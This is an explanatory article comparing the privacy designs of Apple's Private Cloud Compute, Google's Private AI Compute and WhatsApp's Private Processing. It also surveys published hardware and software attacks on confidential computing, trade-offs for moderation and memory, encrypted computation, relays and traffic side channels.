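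Under the fifth requirement, Apple logs a new release's fingerprint before phones will trust the release, but it has up to 90 days to publish the software itself. A bad version could therefore run for almost three months before outsiders could examine it. Apple couldn't remove the log entry undetected, though, so it would be risking its reputation for a fairly short period of access.

### Moving onto Google's servers

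In June 2026 Apple announced that PCC would also run in Google's data centers. The servers there run AFM 3 Cloud Pro, Apple's model for the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning and tool use. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, these servers combine Nvidia GPUs, Intel processors with a confidential-computing feature called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) say in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders can inspect that layer too.

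Apple added two protections because it doesn't own the hardware. First, it requires at least two roots of trust, from independent vendors, for any part that could leak user data if compromised. Roots of trust are the components whose signatures the other checks depend on. If each had a 1% chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 0.01%. But the failures may be related, since someone who gets into the building could attack both.

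The second is a ledger of all the Google hardware in the PCC fleet. Apple can add entries but can't change old ones without being detected. This should make it harder to slip a tampered machine into a shipment to the data center.

The arrangement also divides control between the two companies. Google controls the machines, but Apple's devices trust only software that Apple has approved. On its own servers, Apple controls both the hardware and the software. The division helps protect against dishonest insiders, since one at Google would have to get past Apple's software checks and one at Apple wouldn't have free access to Google's buildings.

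InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) quotes Jonathan Sandhu, a systems architect with a less generous view. He thinks Apple needed Google's ability to run the models and then had to find a way to use it without ruining its privacy story. Apple could have had this business reason for moving and still have built good protections.

Sandhu also asked what happens if a government demands something of Google that Apple would have fought. A demand for past prompts should produce nothing, because the servers don't keep them. Google would find it harder to comply with a demand to start recording, because phones would refuse altered software unless Apple approved it. A government could pressure Apple instead, but the new version would have to appear in the public log. The remaining worry is an order that lets someone tamper with the hardware.

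### Have the promised protections arrived?

Apple said the Google servers would be "gradually ramping towards the complete set" of protections during the summer preview, but it didn't list what was missing. In early July, Christoffel (2026) reported in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* that some apps on iOS 26, the version then in general use, had already begun using Google's servers. So some ordinary users were apparently sending data there before the protections were complete, though Apple asked their permission.

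Apple also promised to publish all the software, provide research tools, give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and update its security guide later in the year. In July, InfoQ still described the guide and the research documents as planned. The finished operating systems came out in September, but it is unclear whether all the protections were in place by then, or whether researchers have had the access Apple promised.

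Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers how Apple sets up PCC servers and comes with an outside examination report from the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The examination doesn't settle the question, because it covers the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before Apple announced the move to Google Cloud.

Apple's record on its own servers is better. It has published their software and tools that let researchers run a copy of a PCC server on a Mac, and at least one researcher has used them to find a serious flaw. This record is a reason to expect Apple to keep its newer promises, but until it does, users have to take more on trust with the Google version than with the original.

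### What Google and WhatsApp let outsiders check

Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025 to run its Gemini models on sensitive data such as the contents of a phone's screen. In the first version, Google's servers checked one another against reference values that Google kept internally. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that Google published fingerprints of the server programs and let outside auditors examine the programs and their source code. People can use a fingerprint to detect that a program has changed, but not to learn what it does, so everyone except the auditors had to take much of the system on trust.

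In September 2026, Google released a tamper-proof public record of its server software and the results of an independent audit, according to *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026). Devices will be able to confirm that the software is genuine before they send personal data, much as iPhones do with PCC.

WhatsApp's Private Processing system can summarize unread messages and suggest replies. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, also uses it for Incognito Chat, a mode for talking to Meta's chatbot that TechRepublic's *Meta AI Incognito Chat* (2026) examines. According to Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), the phone checks the server's software against a log kept by Cloudflare. Having another company keep the log is an advantage over Apple's arrangement. But Meta describes it as a simple log, without the mathematical structure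 that would make a removed entry easy to detect, so users have to trust Cloudflare.

Meta lets eligible researchers inspect its programs but keeps its models and system prompts private, and it stresses that neither is code. But system prompts, the standing instructions to a model, influence what the model does with a message, including which words it sends to a search engine.

| | PCC on Apple's servers | PCC on Google Cloud | Private AI Compute | Private Processing |
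|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the software | Apple | Apple | Google | Meta |
| Who runs the data center | Apple | Google | Google | Meta |
| Main hardware | Apple chips | Intel, Nvidia and Google's Titan | AMD and Google's TPUs | AMD and Nvidia |
| What outsiders can inspect | Server software, within 90 days | The same, by Apple's promise | Programs and source code for auditors; a public record of the software | Programs, for eligible researchers, but not models or system prompts |

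Web searches are a gap in WhatsApp's protection. If answering a prompt requires current information, the model writes a search query and sends it in readable text through Meta's ordinary systems to a search company. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and it limits each prompt to five queries of up to 100 characters each, but 500 characters is still enough to describe a medical problem in some detail. Users can see the exact queries afterward, and they can turn web search off.

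WhatsApp also lets users export a report listing what they sent to Private Processing, what came back and which software handled it. This is better evidence than most chatbot users get, but people have to turn the reports on.

Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) argue in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the digital rights group EFF, that adding AI to private messaging is still a problem. (A TEE, or trusted execution environment, is the isolated part of a machine that confidential computing creates.) End-to-end encryption relies on mathematics that people have studied for decades, while Private Processing also relies on the chips and a large amount of code having no serious flaws. Meta acknowledges that Private Processing's guarantees are of a different kind. Private Processing is a clear improvement over an ordinary chatbot, but it adds risk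 for someone whose messages currently go only to a friend.

### Flaws in the software

Attestation shows that a server runs the published software, but that software can contain mistakes. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, found one in the code that sets up PCC servers. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw let an attacker write files with the highest level of access and redirect a server's telemetry, including measurements about its AI requests. Apple paid a $150,000 reward, which Belfiore also reported in *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026).

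Selmanaj worked on a research copy, and redirecting telemetry is less serious than reading prompts. An attacker would also have needed to control the server's startup configuration, which few people outside Apple could do. But PCC is supposed to protect users from Apple insiders too, so that requirement is less reassuring than it would be elsewhere. Selmanaj found the flaw with Apple's own tools, which also shows the value of research access.

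WhatsApp's system had more problems before its launch. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 issues, eight of them high-severity. Some could have let a malicious insider run unapproved code on a server that still passed its attestation check. Another could have let an attacker who broke into one server once impersonate a genuine server indefinitely. Meta fixed 16 of the issues completely and four partly, and chose not to fix eight minor ones. Trail of Bits concluded that confidential computing can work for private AI, but only if developers get hundreds of details right.

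Such audits have limits. NCC Group (2025), which also reviewed WhatsApp's system, noted that its time was limited and the code might change before launch. It also pointed out that the system relies on outside companies such as Fastly and Cloudflare.

NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay in Google's system could unmask users under certain conditions. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google considered the risk low because so many people use the system at once. That is probably right when the system is busy, but it means the protection depends partly on how many other people are using it.

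### Attacks by someone in the data center

Researchers have also broken the hardware protections. In *Battering RAM* (2025), De Meulemeester and colleagues used a device costing about $50 that someone with brief physical access could install in a server. On Intel machines, it let them read and alter data in protected memory. On AMD machines, it defeated attestation, so a tampered-with server could still appear genuine. The attack worked only on machines with DDR4, an older type of memory.

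*TEE.fail* (2025), by Chuang and colleagues, extended the problem to newer DDR5 memory. The equipment cost less than $1,000, and the researchers again needed physical access to the server. They obtained keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. An attacker with these keys could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one. The researchers also showed that this could undermine attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, and they extracted secret keys from software on AMD's protected machines.

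Intel and AMD replied that their products don't promise to prevent physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it had no plans for a fix. Nvidia pointed to physical security in data centers as a way to reduce the risk. These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents servers and mainly worries about hackers and other customers, but less reasonable when a company advertises that even it can't read a user's messages, because that company has physical access to the servers.

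The research matters for PCC on Google Cloud, which uses Intel TDX and Nvidia GPUs. Apple says it doesn't rely on those features alone. The hardware ledger and the second root of trust should help against a stolen signing key, because an attacker would also have to make an unlisted machine look like one of Apple's. They would help less if someone tampered with a listed machine. Apple's own PCC servers are harder to tamper with, because Apple photographs their components in high resolution at the factory, seals each server with a tamper switch and checks it again on arrival. An outside observer monitors the process.

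Meta has had to take similar precautions. It limits which processors its system trusts and publishes their identities in its log. Meta acknowledges in its white paper that the Nvidia GPUs it uses don't encrypt their own memory and that the links between them aren't encrypted. It argues that the links are very fast and that nobody sells equipment for listening in on them. That may hold for now, but *TEE.fail* describes how researchers built their own equipment for a different connection quite cheaply. Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs, which Apple uses at Google, can encrypt the links between GPUs.

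Google's new hardware still depends on other chipmakers. In November 2026, TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reported that Google had paired its first confidential AI chip, the TPU 8tx, with AMD processors. Google probably chose them because the confidential software it had already put through audits runs only on that type of processor.

Confidential computing is still useful despite these weaknesses. An ordinary chatbot company can read millions of stored conversations from a desk. With confidential computing, a dishonest employee would have to tamper with hardware in a guarded building, and would get only the requests that passed through it afterward. That is much harder to do on a large scale and much easier to notice.

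### The cost of keeping nothing

A server that keeps no data between requests has to do more computation. With Private Processing, the phone sends the whole conversation with each new message, and the server has to process all of that text again because it deletes the key-value cache after each request.

If each turn adds the same amount of text, the input that the server has to process over *n* turns, compared with a server that keeps the cache, is:

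extra work = (n + 1) ÷ 2

A 20-turn conversation therefore takes about 10.5 times as much input processing. With 500 tokens per turn, that is 105,000 tokens instead of 10,000. Generating the replies takes as much work as before, so the total work grows by a smaller factor, but long conversations are still more expensive to run this way.

Forgetting is also inconvenient for users, who may want an assistant to remember what they said yesterday. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a plan to add memory to Private AI Compute, which had previously erased everything at the end of a task. Google would store each person's data in encrypted form, and only that person's devices would hold the keys. When the user asks something, the device would connect to a protected server, which would briefly decrypt the data, answer, save anything new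 and encrypt it again.

Meta's AI glasses will similarly use Private Processing to protect data in storage as well as during a task, according to *Meta locks itself out of user data on its AI glasses* (Pogorelec, 2026).

These designs can store a conversation while making it harder for the company to read. But storing conversations also gives attackers more to steal. An attacker who breaks into a stateless server gets only the requests passing through at the time, while one who gets the keys to a stored memory could read months of someone's conversations. Police with an unlocked phone might be able to read them too.

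### Moderation without a log

All of these systems can check a request while they answer it. A classifier can run inside the protected server, read the unencrypted text, and block the request or give a safer answer. WhatsApp sends the whole conversation with each new message, so a classifier there can also detect a request built up over several turns.

The classifier can't report its results to anyone, and Meta designed Private Processing so that its staff can't infer them even from the amount of traffic the classifier receives. Without a record of earlier alarms, nobody can review an account for a pattern, and finding such patterns is Anthropic's main reason for storing text from its strongest models. Single-use credentials deliberately make this harder by preventing the company from connecting two requests from the same person.

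If a user of such a system described a planned shooting in five separate conversations, the classifier could refuse to help each time and suggest a crisis line. No employee would read the messages, close the account or call the police. By contrast, OpenAI's staff saw the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations and had the chance to report them.

Companies could still limit some misuse without reading messages. Google has a separate server that checks devices and limits how many requests each can make, without seeing the requests. This limit would slow down someone trying hundreds of versions of a dangerous prompt, though it would also slow down an innocent heavy user. Google can also collect anonymous totals from protected servers. In principle, the company could use these totals to notice that a classifier was raising more alarms than usual, and so learn of a new kind of attack without learning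 who was behind it.

A server with private memory might do better, because software inside it could compare a new request with the user's earlier ones and respond more cautiously without any employee reading them. But if the software could also send a warning to the company, users would have to trust that it did so only in serious cases. Researchers could check the code that sends the warning, but they would have trouble checking the model that classifies cases as serious. Even a rare warning would break the promise that only the user can read the data.

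How much this matters depends on what the model can do, as with checks on the user's own device, and companies have made different choices. InfoQ contrasts PCC with Claude Fable 5 on Amazon's cloud, where customers were used to the model's developer never seeing their data until Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule.

Hiding prompts from the operator protects users from the company, but it also leaves less evidence when the chatbot itself does harm, which can protect the company from legal claims. A family that wanted to show what WhatsApp's assistant had told a relative would need the relative's phone, and would have a full report only if the relative had turned reports on.

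### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on data it can't decrypt. The user encrypts the prompt, the server runs the model on the encrypted numbers, and only the user can decrypt the answer. This doesn't rely on a trusted chip, so a broken processor or a dishonest employee wouldn't expose the prompt or the answer.

The obstacle is speed. *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park and colleagues, 2026) describes running the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 this way on eight graphics cards. Each token took about 33 seconds, so a 500-token reply would take more than four and a half hours. An ordinary laptop can run a compressed model of that size at a comfortable reading speed, without the prompt ever leaving the machine. Encrypted computation would make more sense for models too large for home computers, but those would be even slower.

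Moderation is also harder. A server could run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but only the user could decrypt the result.

### Relays that hide the sender

A simpler service hides who is asking. DuckDuckGo's Duck.ai, for example, passes prompts to models from several companies without the user's internet address, so the model company can't easily connect a question with a person. This helps people who don't want questions about debt or depression attached to an account.

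But the model company can still read the text, and the user also has to trust the relay service. A prompt that includes a résumé or a home address identifies its writer even if it comes through a relay. PCC uses a relay too, but the prompt is encrypted so that the relay can't read it, and the servers keep no record of it.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

People on the same network can see the timing and size of encrypted traffic, even if they can't read it. Chatbots usually send replies a few tokens at a time, so the size and timing of the pieces depend partly on the text. In *Whisper Leak* (2025), McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering in traffic from 28 language models.

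The classifiers worked well on most of the models. In a simulation with 10,000 other conversations for each one about money laundering, they raised no false alarms for many of the models, though they missed most of the target conversations. If a network carried a million conversations and 100 were on the subject, catching 5% of those would identify about five people, with hardly anyone flagged by mistake. This is a surprisingly strong result, because earlier examples of screening for rare subjects produced mostly false alarms. However, the observer has to choose a subject in advance and collect examples from the same model.

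An internet provider, a government that controls one, or someone on the same Wi-Fi could try this. They couldn't read the question or the answer, but they might learn the subject, which in some countries could be enough to put a person in danger. OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral responded by adding random amounts of extra data to replies, which makes the sizes less informative. Companies can also send tokens in larger groups, though the reply then appears less smoothly.

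The study tested ordinary chatbot services, not PCC or its rivals. Confidential computing alone wouldn't prevent this kind of attack, because the observer watches the connection without accessing the server. A relay wouldn't prevent it either if the observer is between the user and the relay. A model on the user's own computer produces no such traffic unless it searches the web.
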